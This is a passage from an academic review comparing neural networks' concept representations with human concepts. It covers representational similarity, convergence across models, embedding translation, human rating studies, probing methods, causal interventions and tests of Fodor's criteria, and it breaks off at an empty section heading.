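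Representational Similarity Analysis can also give a high score to systems that respond to entirely different things. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of one system that represents only how shiny objects are and another that represents only their shape. If the pictures show balloons, light bulbs and dogs, both systems will put balloons near light bulbs and far from dogs.

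To show that this can happen in practice, they trained a network to sort ordinary photographs into ten categories. They then trained a second network on the same photographs, each with one pixel altered at a position that indicated its category. They chose the positions so that the distances between them mirrored the distances between categories in the first network. The second network learned to rely on the pixel and did little better than chance without it. Yet when the test pictures contained the pixel, the two networks' geometries matched almost as well as those of two normally trained networks.

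With a similar manipulation, a network that relied entirely on a small patch in each picture matched the geometry of recordings from macaque visual cortex as well as a network trained on the unaltered pictures did.

Dujmović and colleagues contrived these demonstrations, placing the pixels and patches to produce the match. They argue that ordinary sets of pictures create the same problem because the categories pictured form a hierarchy. Dogs and cats are more like each other than like aeroplanes in shape, colour and texture, so a system that uses shape and one that uses texture could still agree about the broad groups.

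Someone who thinks content consists only of relations could say that the two networks had the same content as long as the pixel was there. That is hard to believe, given that one of them couldn't recognise a dog in an unaltered photograph. The better conclusion is that researchers should vary the stimuli to separate properties that usually go together. In the pixel experiment, the match disappeared when the test pictures lacked the pixel.

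### Do different networks converge?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which says that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, whatever kind of data they learned from. Part of their evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten nearest pictures in a vision model's space and the ten captions nearest to its own caption in a language model's space, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those pictures. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it tended to share with the vision model.

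Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the measurement with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, and found an overlap that was small but far above chance. On average, the two models shared 1.35 neighbours out of ten, whereas lists chosen at random would share about 0.1.

Researchers have since disputed what the growing overlap shows. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some scores rise with model size even when the representations have nothing in common. When vectors have many dimensions and there are few samples, measures that use all the distances at once give unrelated networks a score well above zero. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so at least one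 pair is more likely to score high by chance.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the pictures and repeated the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. They counted only the part of a score that exceeded nearly all the shuffled results as agreement. When they measured agreement with centred kernel alignment, a common measure of overall geometry, the correlation between the models' agreement and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When they measured it by shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which things are near each other, but not on their overall arrangement.

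Koepke and colleagues thought even this was too generous. In a set of only 1,024 pictures, two models may have the same nearest neighbour because the set contains no closer match. In a set of millions, the pictures nearest to a photograph of a car might show other cars at the same angle, while the nearest captions might describe the same model of car from any angle. With 15 million items, the average overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell to 0.08 out of ten. The overlap stayed stable only when the list of neighbours grew in proportion to the set, to 1% of its size.

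Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that this fall is at least partly an effect of scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbours out of millions are much closer to it than its ten nearest out of a thousand. Koepke and colleagues would agree that this makes the test finer, but agreement between two language models, or between two vision models, stayed high on the same large sets. Networks can therefore share fine distinctions, but a network trained on pictures and one trained on text mostly don't.

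Short captions might explain the difference, since they leave out most of what a picture shows. Koepke and colleagues tested this with descriptions of up to 500 words. Agreement improved with longer descriptions, but only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words. At that point, the correlation between language and vision models over all distances was only 51% to 58% as high as the correlation between two vision models. They also tested 55 language models and found that, among the newest, those that did better on reasoning tests no longer agreed more with DINOv2. The original trend partly continued for tests of text prediction and common sense.

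In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate two questions that earlier comparisons had combined. The first is whether models share only near neighbours or the whole arrangement of items. The second is whether they match only in which items are related or also in how far apart those items are. To compare whole arrangements, they joined all the items in each space by the shortest possible network of links, known as a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that two models shared. This overlap increased with model size, as the number of shared neighbours did.

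They then gave a shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two models. The weight is exp(−|log *d*₁ − log *d*₂|/τ), where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the link's scaled lengths in the two models and τ controls how strict the comparison is. For each τ, the table gives the weight of a link that is 10% longer in one model than in the other, and the share of the original agreement that You and colleagues found.

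| τ | Weight of a link that differs by 10% | Agreement left, neighbours | Agreement left, tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores had to fall because a smaller τ penalises every mismatch more. But larger models also lost much of their advantage as the test became stricter, so they don't seem to be converging on the same distances.

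Whether models converge on an overall arrangement is still open. Every minimum spanning tree links each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of those the models shared. Comparing trees therefore mostly repeats the test of near neighbours. But they also found a problem with the evidence against global convergence. Gröger and colleagues calculated the agreement expected by chance from the best pair of layers, so that chance level could itself rise with model size. In one family of language models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, either in the middle or at the end, the trend in the corrected scores didn't change direction.

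The evidence supports the view that networks that learned from different kinds of data relate items to each other in approximately the same way, mainly at the level of broad categories. We can't yet conclude much about single concepts, because the items in these studies were whole pictures and captions. Two models could both represent two café scenes as similar without representing coffee in similar ways.

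### Translating between spaces without a dictionary

If two spaces have nearly the same shape, we should be able to translate between them without knowing in advance which points correspond. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for text embeddings, which are single vectors that represent whole passages and are widely used in search engines. They trained their system, vec2vec, on a million passages embedded by one model and a million different passages embedded by another, so the training data contained no matched pairs.

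During training, vec2vec had to produce translated vectors that were hard for a second network to distinguish from genuine ones. A vector translated into the other space and back also had to end up close to where it started, and vectors that were similar before translation had to be similar afterwards. To test the result, Jha and colleagues translated the embedding of a passage and checked which of 8,192 genuine embeddings was closest. The closest was the embedding of the same passage in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of models.

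In six of the twenty translations, the untranslated vectors already gave the right answer at least 99% of the time, so this was no achievement. In the other fourteen, the untranslated vectors were almost never right, yet vec2vec's results also ranged from 82% to 100%. Those fourteen are good evidence that the shape of a space can be enough to match its points with those of another. They also answer the 1992 challenge in practice, since nobody had to specify what any dimension stood for.

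*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) obtained results as good or better with a much simpler method, somewhat like Goldstone and Rogosky's. The method sorts each set of embeddings into clusters and pairs the clusters of one space with those of the other by comparing the similarities among them. It then describes every passage by its similarity to each of the paired clusters and finds a rotation that brings matching passages together. A single attempt at pairing often goes wrong, so Dar repeats this step and combines the results. The final translation is linear, so these spaces differ by little more than a rotation.

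All these models learned from text, and Jha and colleagues expect such translation to work only between networks trained on the same kind of data with the same objective. It also worked less well on unfamiliar material. They trained vec2vec on questions and answers drawn from Wikipedia, and when they tested it on medical records, it found the right match for one pair of models only 1% of the time, with the correct record ranked about 1,414th out of 8,192 on average. The only perfect scores were for two models whose embeddings of the Wikipedia passages already matched without translation.

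Even a perfect translation between two representational spaces wouldn't determine what their points refer to. It would match the point for "water" in a network trained on Earth's texts with the point for "water" in its duplicate on Twin Earth, though externalists would say the two points represent different liquids.

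## How closely models' concepts resemble people's

Whether a network's concepts are close enough to people's depends partly on how much people's own concepts differ.

### How much people differ

People mean different things by "equity" or "intelligence", but we might expect them to agree about ordinary nouns. According to *Avoiding Conflict*, the philosopher Diego Marconi assumed that speakers know some words, such as "spoon", in practically the same way.

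In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied people's concepts of ten animals and ten American politicians. Each of 1,799 people got one target, such as a finch, and judged which of two other animals, such as a whale or a penguin, was more similar to it. They did this for all 36 pairs of the other nine animals (or politicians, if the target was one). Every question came up twice, and people gave the same answer 88% of the time, so they weren't just guessing.

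The researchers then sorted the people who had the same target into groups. Two people belonged in the same group if their answers differed only about as much as one person's answers differ from one occasion to the next. The researchers added another group only if doing so explained the answers much better. With about 90 people per target, they found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. A sample misses rare variants, so they also used a formula from ecology that estimates how many species live in an area from how many turn up only a few times. They concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning.

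These numbers matter because no single group includes nearly everybody. Two people picked at random had a 14% to 70% chance of having the same variant of an animal concept, and a 13% to 33% chance for a politician. People were mostly unaware of this. When they guessed how many others would agree with an answer, they typically said about two thirds, even for answers that hardly anyone else gave.

In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about 105 features, such as whether a finch is smart. Their answers formed similar numbers of groups. Almost everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

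The exact counts depend on the questions, and Marti and colleagues expect more questions to reveal more variants. Some people may also have disagreed about what "graceful" means rather than about seals. The main difficulty is deciding whether the groups have different concepts or only different conceptions of the same things. Two people who disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin are both talking about finches. If sharing a concept only requires sharing a referent, the experiment gives no reason to doubt that they share FINCH.

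Anyone who identifies a concept by its similarity to other concepts and also demands an exact match faces a serious problem. By that standard, most pairs of people don't share concepts of politicians such as Richard Nixon, and many don't share the concept of a finch. So we can't fault a network for having a concept of a finch that isn't exactly like yours. We can still ask how close it comes, and most research comparing models with people has tried to measure that.

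### Ratings of words

Psychologists have asked people to rate thousands of words, for example on how pleasant their meanings are. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Qihui Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave the same tasks to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. They compared the models' ratings with people's for about 4,442 English words on 18 scales. Seven scales, rated by 829 people, covered properties such as pleasantness, size and how easy something is to imagine. The other eleven, rated by 3,500 people, covered six senses and five parts of the body. One question was how much people experience a flower by smelling it.

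The models did best on the first seven scales. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions with the hand or arm. Differences between concrete and abstract words didn't explain this pattern.

Qihui Xu and colleagues also tested, for each model and scale, whether the model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. They found no evidence of lower agreement in 16 of 28 cases for the first seven scales, but in only 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for the body. Those six cases for the senses and the body all came from GPT-4.

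On pleasantness, all four models agreed with individuals more than individuals agreed with each other. An average of many people's ratings would do the same, so this doesn't show that the models are more human than people are. Suppose each person's ratings are the sum of a shared part and a personal part that varies just as much. Two people's ratings then have a correlation of 0.5, but the shared part alone has a correlation of √0.5, or about 0.71, with each person's ratings. A model trained on millions of people's writing may come close to the shared part.

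A high correlation with people's average ratings shows that a model's answers follow typical opinion, but not that its concept matches any particular person's. If half of people think seals are very graceful and half think they aren't graceful at all, the average rating matches nobody's opinion. Correlation also ignores differences in level, so a model that rated every word exactly two points above the average would still have a perfect correlation.

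The wording of the questions raises another doubt. When the researchers asked ChatGPT how much it experienced a word through the senses, it kept replying that it had no body, so they asked how much "human beings" experience it instead. A model could answer this well because it knows a lot about people, just as a colour-blind designer may know which colours other people find similar. The human ratings are also public, so a model might have seen some of them in training.

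### Does training on pictures help?

Qihui Xu and colleagues studied the effect of visual training by comparing GPT-4 and Gemini, which learned from images as well as text, with GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which learned only from text. In people's ratings, some scales, such as how easy a thing is to imagine, correlate strongly with the scale for sight, while others, such as taste, hardly do. The more closely a scale was related to sight, the more GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5. This relation explained about 70% of the variation in improvement across scales, compared with about 26% for Gemini and PaLM.

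But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and some of the results are hard to attribute to pictures. In the comparison with individuals, for example, GPT-3.5 fell short of the human benchmark for taste by 2.79 standard deviations, and GPT-4 by 0.05. The researchers also found that DeepSeek-V3, a later model that processes only text, performed about as well as GPT-4. Pictures probably help with visual properties, but better training on text seems able to produce much of the same improvement.

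### Choosing the odd one out

Researchers can show people three objects and ask which is least like the other two, instead of asking for ratings. The THINGS collection has pictures of 1,854 everyday objects, and more than 12,000 people have made 4.7 million such choices about them. People often disagree, so no method could predict every choice. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) puts the highest possible accuracy at 67.22%, while guessing would be right a third of the time. A model that matched people's choices in 60% of cases would therefore be close to that maximum.

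In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked two models the same questions. ChatGPT-3.5 received descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the pictures. For each model, the researchers then looked for a small set of dimensions, such as how strongly an object is related to food, that could predict the model's choices. They kept 66 dimensions per model and compared them with 66 that earlier researchers had derived from people's choices.

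Thirty-one of ChatGPT's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's had a correlation above 0.4 with a human dimension. ChatGPT lacked the human dimensions for red, white, black and tubular things, and it had separate dimensions for hot drinks and frozen treats. Gemini had some dimensions for shape, such as roundness, but none for particular colours, even though its input included the pictures.

Both people and models can make distinctions that don't appear as dimensions in their choices. Du and colleagues point out that people can tell vegetables from nuts, although their choices reflected a broader dimension for food. Likewise, ChatGPT could have said that tomatoes are red if someone had asked. It also had only general descriptions of the objects, whereas people were looking at a particular tomato. With descriptions of the individual pictures, its choices would have been closer to people's.

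These results are about the models' answers. To find out whether the models' internal activity matches their answers, Du and colleagues examined two models that anyone can inspect, using 48 of the objects. For each model, they calculated how similar the objects were according to its answers, and how close together its internal vectors for them were.

| Model | Answers compared with internal vectors | Answers compared with people | Internal vectors compared with people |
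|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Qwen2-VL's answers resembled people's much more than its internal vectors did. So a chatbot that sorts objects as people do may have features that match people's concepts less closely. Comparing vectors could underestimate the match, though, because simple distances between them may miss information that the model uses when it answers.

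### Looking at internal vectors

How well a model's internal vectors match people's judgments depends a lot on how researchers obtain the vectors. Ningyu Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, worked mainly with LLaMA3-70B, a text-only model not trained on human preferences. They gave it a few descriptions paired with the right words, followed by a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and recorded the model's activation vector as it predicted the matching word. Using a description avoids the ambiguity of a word like "bat", which has two meanings.

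With 24 examples, the model found the right word for 89% of the objects in THINGS. Its vectors also contained a lot of information about how people see the objects. When the researchers used distances between vectors to choose the odd one out, they matched people's choices 52.4% of the time, a little over halfway between chance and the ceiling. FastText, an older method with one fixed vector per word, reached 43.5%.

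The vectors did better on graded properties. People had rated items on 52 combinations of category and property, such as the speed and size of animals or the age of clothing. The median correlation between ratings predicted from the vectors and people's average ratings was 0.82, compared with 0.95 between one half of the human raters and the other.

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. They tested more than 40 models on 1,049 items in 34 categories, taken from psychology experiments of the 1970s. They sorted each model's vectors into as many groups as people use. The overlap between these groups and the human categories was about 0.55, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means identical groups.

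The models did worse on typicality. People think a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, so Shani and colleagues checked whether the vector for "robin" was also closer to the vector for "bird". For most models, the correlation between closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. The highest correlation, 0.38, came from BERT, a much smaller and older model.

This matters for prototype theories, which hold that distance from typical cases partly defines a concept. But the low scores came from the fixed vectors a model assigns to words before it processes a sentence, while Ningyu Xu's team used vectors a model produced after processing a description and several examples. Shani's team also tried deeper layers, and the layers that separated the categories best matched typicality even less well, so processing alone doesn't explain the difference. Models may represent graded properties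 without placing the word for a category near its best examples.

Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress information more than people do. They score a set of categories by

*L* = *I*(*X*; *C*) + β × spread.

Here *I*(*X*; *C*) is how many bits an item's category provides about which item it is, and spread is the average squared distance between items and the centre of their category. β sets how much the spread counts. A low score means the categories are few or broad but still group similar items. Groups derived from models always scored lower than human categories, and the researchers take this to mean that people give up efficiency to keep richer distinctions.

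This comparison deserves little weight because it was almost certain to favor the models' groups. People's categories don't have vectors of their own, so their spread has to be calculated from a model's vectors, and the algorithm that formed the models' groups was designed to make that spread small.

### Brain activity

Vectors that match people's judgments may also help predict their brain activity. Using scans of people looking at pictures from THINGS, Ningyu Xu and colleagues found that LLaMA's vectors predicted activity in many areas, especially those that respond to objects, faces and places. In the areas that process an image first, vectors derived from people's similarity judgments explained activity that LLaMA's didn't. Du and colleagues found that ChatGPT's dimensions did about 60% as well as human ones on one measure of agreement with the brain and 90% as well on another. For Gemini,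 the figures were about 85% and nearly 100%.

In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) recorded magnetic fields from the brain of a person telling eight stories in Mandarin, and later from the brains of 22 people listening to the recordings. Twenty other people and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated 766 words from the stories on ten dimensions. Both sets of ratings helped explain how the listeners' brain activity followed the speaker's, beyond what the sound of the speech explained. Larger models came closer to the human pattern, but gaps remained, especially for emotion, social meaning and whether something is alive.

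This experiment tested whether a model's ratings could stand in for people's; it didn't compare brains with anything inside the model. Even when researchers use a model's internal vectors to predict brain activity, a good prediction shows only that the vectors carry information related to that activity. As the comparisons of geometry showed, systems that respond to different properties can produce similar patterns.

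### Rating a word and saying what comes to mind

Most of these models are now old, but Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They concentrated on abstract words such as "justice", which don't refer to anything one can see or touch. People still connect such words with experience. "Art" may remind someone of a colourful painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe.

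In two experiments, the researchers asked the models to list the properties or situations that came to mind for each word, as people had done in earlier studies. The researchers sorted the responses into types, which in the first experiment were the senses and movement, inner states and emotion, social matters, and associations between words. They then calculated whether a model used each type for the same words as people did. In a third experiment, the models rated words directly on 14 scales, including colour, emotion and morality.

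| Task | Words | Best model's correlation with people | Correlation between groups of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| List four properties | 293 | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| List five properties | 236 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Rate on 14 scales | 751 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

When listing properties, the models relied too much on associations between words and mentioned emotions and inner states too rarely. Larger models were better at rating but not reliably better at listing. This suggests that models represent which words people connect with emotion but don't make the same use of that information when they aren't asked about emotion.

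The human figures in the table compare group averages, which smooth out differences between individuals. A single person might also fall well short of 0.97, and ten runs of one model may be more like one person answering ten times than like ten people. But the quirks of individual models can't explain the whole gap, because models from different companies resembled each other much more than they resembled people.

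Chlapanis and colleagues also looked inside two small Gemma models with sparse autoencoders. For most scales, the best-matching latent had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with people's ratings, and some latents matched people better than the model's own ratings did. These correlations are inflated because each latent was picked as the best of many candidates. However, when the researchers strengthened a latent related to social matters, the share of social properties in the model's lists rose by 14.7%.

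Other research has found similar differences between tasks. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), models' ratings of sentences agreed fairly well with people's, but the similarities between sentences implied by those ratings agreed less well. An older study, *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), found that the structure of people's concepts was much the same across tasks, while the structure of a model's concepts varied. If this is still true, how similar a model's concept is to ours may depend on the task, even for a given measure.

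### Where models and people differ

Models' concepts differ most clearly from people's on colour. When Ningyu Xu and colleagues tried to reconstruct the dimensions behind people's similarity judgments from LLaMA's vectors, they had the most trouble with colour, followed by texture and shape. The models that Qihui Xu's team tested were weak on body movement, perhaps because people seldom write down which muscles they use.

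The evidence on emotion is mixed. Models can rate how pleasant a word is almost exactly as people do, yet emotion was among the largest gaps in the brain study, and the newest models mention feelings too rarely when they describe abstract words. These results could both hold if a model has learned which words are pleasant but feelings play a smaller part in its other responses than in people's. Ratings alone wouldn't detect that difference in functional role.

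A model may have the concepts despite such differences. People blind from birth learn about colour largely by inference, and Ningyu Xu and colleagues note that these people's knowledge of it differs markedly from sighted people's. We don't usually conclude that blind people lack the concept RED, or that they mean something else by "red". But they still have touch, hearing, a body that moves and feelings, so the comparison gives more support to the view that a text-only model has the concept RED than to the view that it has every human concept.

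## What probes show about concepts inside a network

Ningyu Xu and colleagues could predict people's ratings of an animal's speed or size from LLaMA's activation vectors, so the vectors must contain the relevant information. But LLaMA may not use that information when it writes about animals. The same doubt arises whenever a probe succeeds, and it matters here because we expect a concept to affect thinking.

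### What a probe's accuracy shows

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation vector by a weight and adds up the results:

*s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

Here *h*₁ to *h*ₙ are the numbers in the vector, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the weights, and *b* is a constant. A probe for plural subjects, for example, might output "plural" whenever the score *s* is above zero. With weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −4, the vector (3, 1) gets a score of 1 and counts as plural, while (1, 2) gets −4 and counts as singular. Researchers adjust the probe's weights and constant until its outputs fit the labels on a set of sentences, then test it on new ones. If there are more than two categories, the probe calculates a score for each and outputs the category with the highest score. If the property is a quantity, such as a year of birth, the score itself is the prediction.

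A probe's weights specify a direction in activation space, so a successful probe provides a candidate for a feature. But its accuracy shows only that a simple rule can recover the label from the activation vectors. The network itself may not use that information.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* adds that many probes can be equally accurate while using different directions, so accuracy can't identify the direction the network uses, if it uses any. A probe may also detect something that merely correlates with the labelled property. Barez and colleagues give the example of a word's frequency, which correlates with its part of speech.

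### Control tasks

Researchers had found several weaknesses in probing and proposed remedies by the time Belinkov (2021) reviewed the method in *Probing Classifiers*. One remedy is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to recover words' parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. ELMo couldn't have learned these labels, so a probe could recover them only by identifying the word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

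| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the one with 1,000 hidden units is nearly as accurate on random labels, so its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

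Control tasks help to detect memorisation, but a selective probe may still read something that the network doesn't use. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) used selectivity to track 12 properties through the training of two language models. It also measured the share of the models' sensitivity to small changes in activity that lay along the probes' directions. Selectivity usually rose throughout training, but for some properties, including part of speech, that share peaked early and then fell. This suggests that a model's predictions can come to depend less on a property that remains easy to read, although sensitivity to small changes is only indirect evidence of use.

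### Removing and replacing information

A more direct test is to remove a property from a network's activity and see whether the network gets worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They trained a linear probe, removed its direction from every activation vector, trained another probe on what was left, and continued until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label. If the weights *w* form a vector of length 1, removing their direction from *h* gives

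*h*′ = *h* − (*w* · *h*)*w*,

where *w* · *h* is the weighted sum from the probe without its constant.

When Elazar and colleagues removed 264 directions related to part of speech, BERT's accuracy at predicting words fell from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing 264 random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. A probe could recognise the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing the most common answer, but removing the directions related to them did not make BERT's predictions worse. Across the six properties in the study, a probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much the property mattered to BERT's predictions.

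In those tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about where phrases begin lowered BERT's accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, so BERT may make slight use of that information.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) sets two standards for these interventions: they should remove the chosen property completely and leave other properties unchanged. Elazar and colleagues probably did not meet the second standard when they removed information about grammatical relations between words, because this meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. BERT's accuracy fell to 7.1%, but removing 738 random directions also lowered it, to 12.3%. A lack of effect can also mislead, because a linear probe may miss information that a network encodes nonlinearly.

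In activation patching, researchers replace part of a network's activity on one input with its activity on another, rather than deleting it, and check whether the output changes. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used it on a network that counts shapes in a picture. The network computes a vector for each small square of the picture and a summary vector that it uses to answer. In the last layers, a probe could predict the total count with more than 90% accuracy from the vector for a square that contained a shape, but replacing that vector no longer changed the answer.

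In the middle layers, probes recovered the count from such vectors much less accurately, yet replacing one of the vectors could change the network's answer. Huang and Chang copied the vector for one shape from a picture with two shapes into a picture that contained only that shape, and the network answered "two" instead of "one". So how accurately a probe recovers information doesn't reliably show whether the network still uses it.

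Probes can also fail to show which layers of a network matter most to its output. According to *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe was perfectly accurate at every layer of Chameleon-7B, although some layers were more important to the model's output than others.

### Freiesleben's two conditions

Freiesleben sets two conditions for a part of a model to represent a concept. The first is coactivation, meaning that the part is active when instances of the concept appear, and a probe provides evidence of this. The second is functional role, meaning that changing the part changes how the concept affects the model's predictions, and removal and patching provide evidence of this. Both conditions come in degrees. A part may be active for most instances but not all, and removing it may impair the model's predictions without destroying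 them. Freiesleben applied these conditions to claims that single units in image classifiers represent concepts. David Bau and colleagues had compared the region of a picture in which a unit was most active with the region that people had marked as, say, an aeroplane. They divided the area of overlap by the total area the two regions covered, and counted a score above 0.04 as a match. Two regions of 100 pixels each need to share only eight to pass (8/192 ≈ 0.042). Even the best examples they presented scored no more than about 0.3.

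The evidence on functional role was also weak. In follow-up work, removing a unit lowered performance on the related class by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. One network had up to 37 units that matched "aeroplane", so the others may have compensated for the loss of one. Freiesleben predicts, but has not shown, that removing all 37 would make little difference. His objection is mainly to single units, and a direction that involves many units might meet both conditions better.

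A part of a network could meet both conditions perfectly without being identical to a human concept. Freiesleben deliberately avoids saying what concepts are, and his conditions don't require the part to combine with other parts the way concepts combine in thought.

### Turning Fodor's criteria into tests

In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) started from a stricter theory, Fodor's five conditions on concepts, and turned most of the conditions into tests that a computer could run. They left out the condition that people learn many of their concepts, since hardly anyone doubts that networks learn.

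Lovering and Pavlick generated pictures in 18 classes. Each class had an invented name and combined one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), one of three shapes (rectangle, oval or polygon) and one of two strokes (clean or fuzzy). A "dax", for instance, consisted of ovals drawn with clean strokes in a horizontal layout. Because the classes were artificial, the researchers knew exactly which simpler concepts each one contained.

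They tested five networks. Three had already been trained on large collections of pictures, two of those networks with captions as well, and the other two were trained only on the new pictures. They trained a linear classifier on each network's output vectors to name the class, and linear probes on the same vectors to detect the layout, shape and stroke. They removed concepts using Elazar and colleagues' method but stopped after the first step.

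| Test | What the system must do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Name pictures correctly, and change the name when a relevant property changes | About 98% correct |
| Same type | Let one detector recognise a concept such as "vertical" in classes that were not used to train it | Largely passed |
| Modularity | Keep shape and stroke detectable after the removal of layout, and likewise for the other properties | Largely passed |
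| Causality | Stop distinguishing layouts when naming classes after the removal of layout, and likewise for the other properties | All five failed |

The results for types and modularity depended on how many classes the detectors were trained on. In the hardest version, a layout detector, for example, was trained on three classes with the same shape and stroke, then tested on other classes. Detectors trained this way were right about 75% of the time, whereas guessing would give 33% for layout or shape and 50% for stroke. Removing one property also sometimes damaged the others in this version. Detectors trained on 15 classes were more accurate.

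The causality results were much clearer. The networks did not meet Fodor's first condition, that concepts act as mental causes and effects. After Lovering and Pavlick removed layout, the detector could no longer recognise it, but the naming classifier still distinguished layouts far more often than chance. Removing more directions didn't help, because the classifier then got worse at every property, including those they wanted to keep.

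### The same, or only similar?

Lovering and Pavlick require tokens of a concept to count as the same, not merely similar. Their reason comes from Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris, but only if "rabbits" means the same thing in both premises.

The networks' activation vectors for two vertical pictures are never exactly alike, so Lovering and Pavlick looked for a procedure that would sort the vectors into types. A detector does this by drawing a boundary and classifying every vector on one side as a token of "vertical". Unlike being "similar enough", being on the same side of a boundary is transitive, so the detector avoids the problem of Ann, Ben and Cara, in which Ann's concept was similar enough to Ben's, and Ben's to Cara's, but Ann's was not similar enough to Cara's.

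But a boundary can also group vectors that are only roughly similar, so a detector may classify vectors together even if the network processes them differently. If we sort tokens by function, they belong to one type only if the network's later processing treats them alike. The causality test came closer to examining this. Success on the test for types is therefore weaker evidence of sameness than it first appears, even apart from the detectors' mistakes.

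### Naming things as a person would

Lovering and Pavlick's grounding test combines two conditions: that people share concepts (publicity) and that things fall under them. To pass, a system has to give each picture the name that an idealised person would give it. The person has to be idealised because, when 150 real people saw three examples of each class and then named new pictures, the majority's answer was the intended one only 63% of the time. Participants often confused clean outlines with fuzzy ones.

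Lovering and Pavlick reply that someone who mistakes a cat for a skunk can still have the concept CAT. This seems right, but it means people can share a concept while naming things differently, so publicity, the sharing of concepts between people, can't consist in naming things alike.

Naming things alike isn't enough to show a shared concept either. In a variant of the experiment, Lovering and Pavlick gave each class its own colour, so a system could name the training pictures correctly by colour alone. When they then mixed up the colours, the pretrained networks went by shape only about half the time. Changing the colours revealed the difference, but researchers can vary only the properties they think of. Some of the naming classifier's agreement with the idealised person also came from its training on the correct names.

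At best, the test shows that the system's concept applies to the same things as a person's. This is close to the weakest standard of publicity, under which people's concepts need only refer to the same things, and meeting even that standard requires evidence about cases nobody has tested. Lovering and Pavlick describe their tests as necessary but not sufficient for meeting Fodor's criteria.

Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, give a reason to expect hidden differences between network features and human concepts. People share concepts partly because they need to communicate, but network training did not include that need. This argument applies well to image classifiers but less well to chatbots, since people reward chatbots for answers they can understand.

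### Did the networks fail, or did the method?

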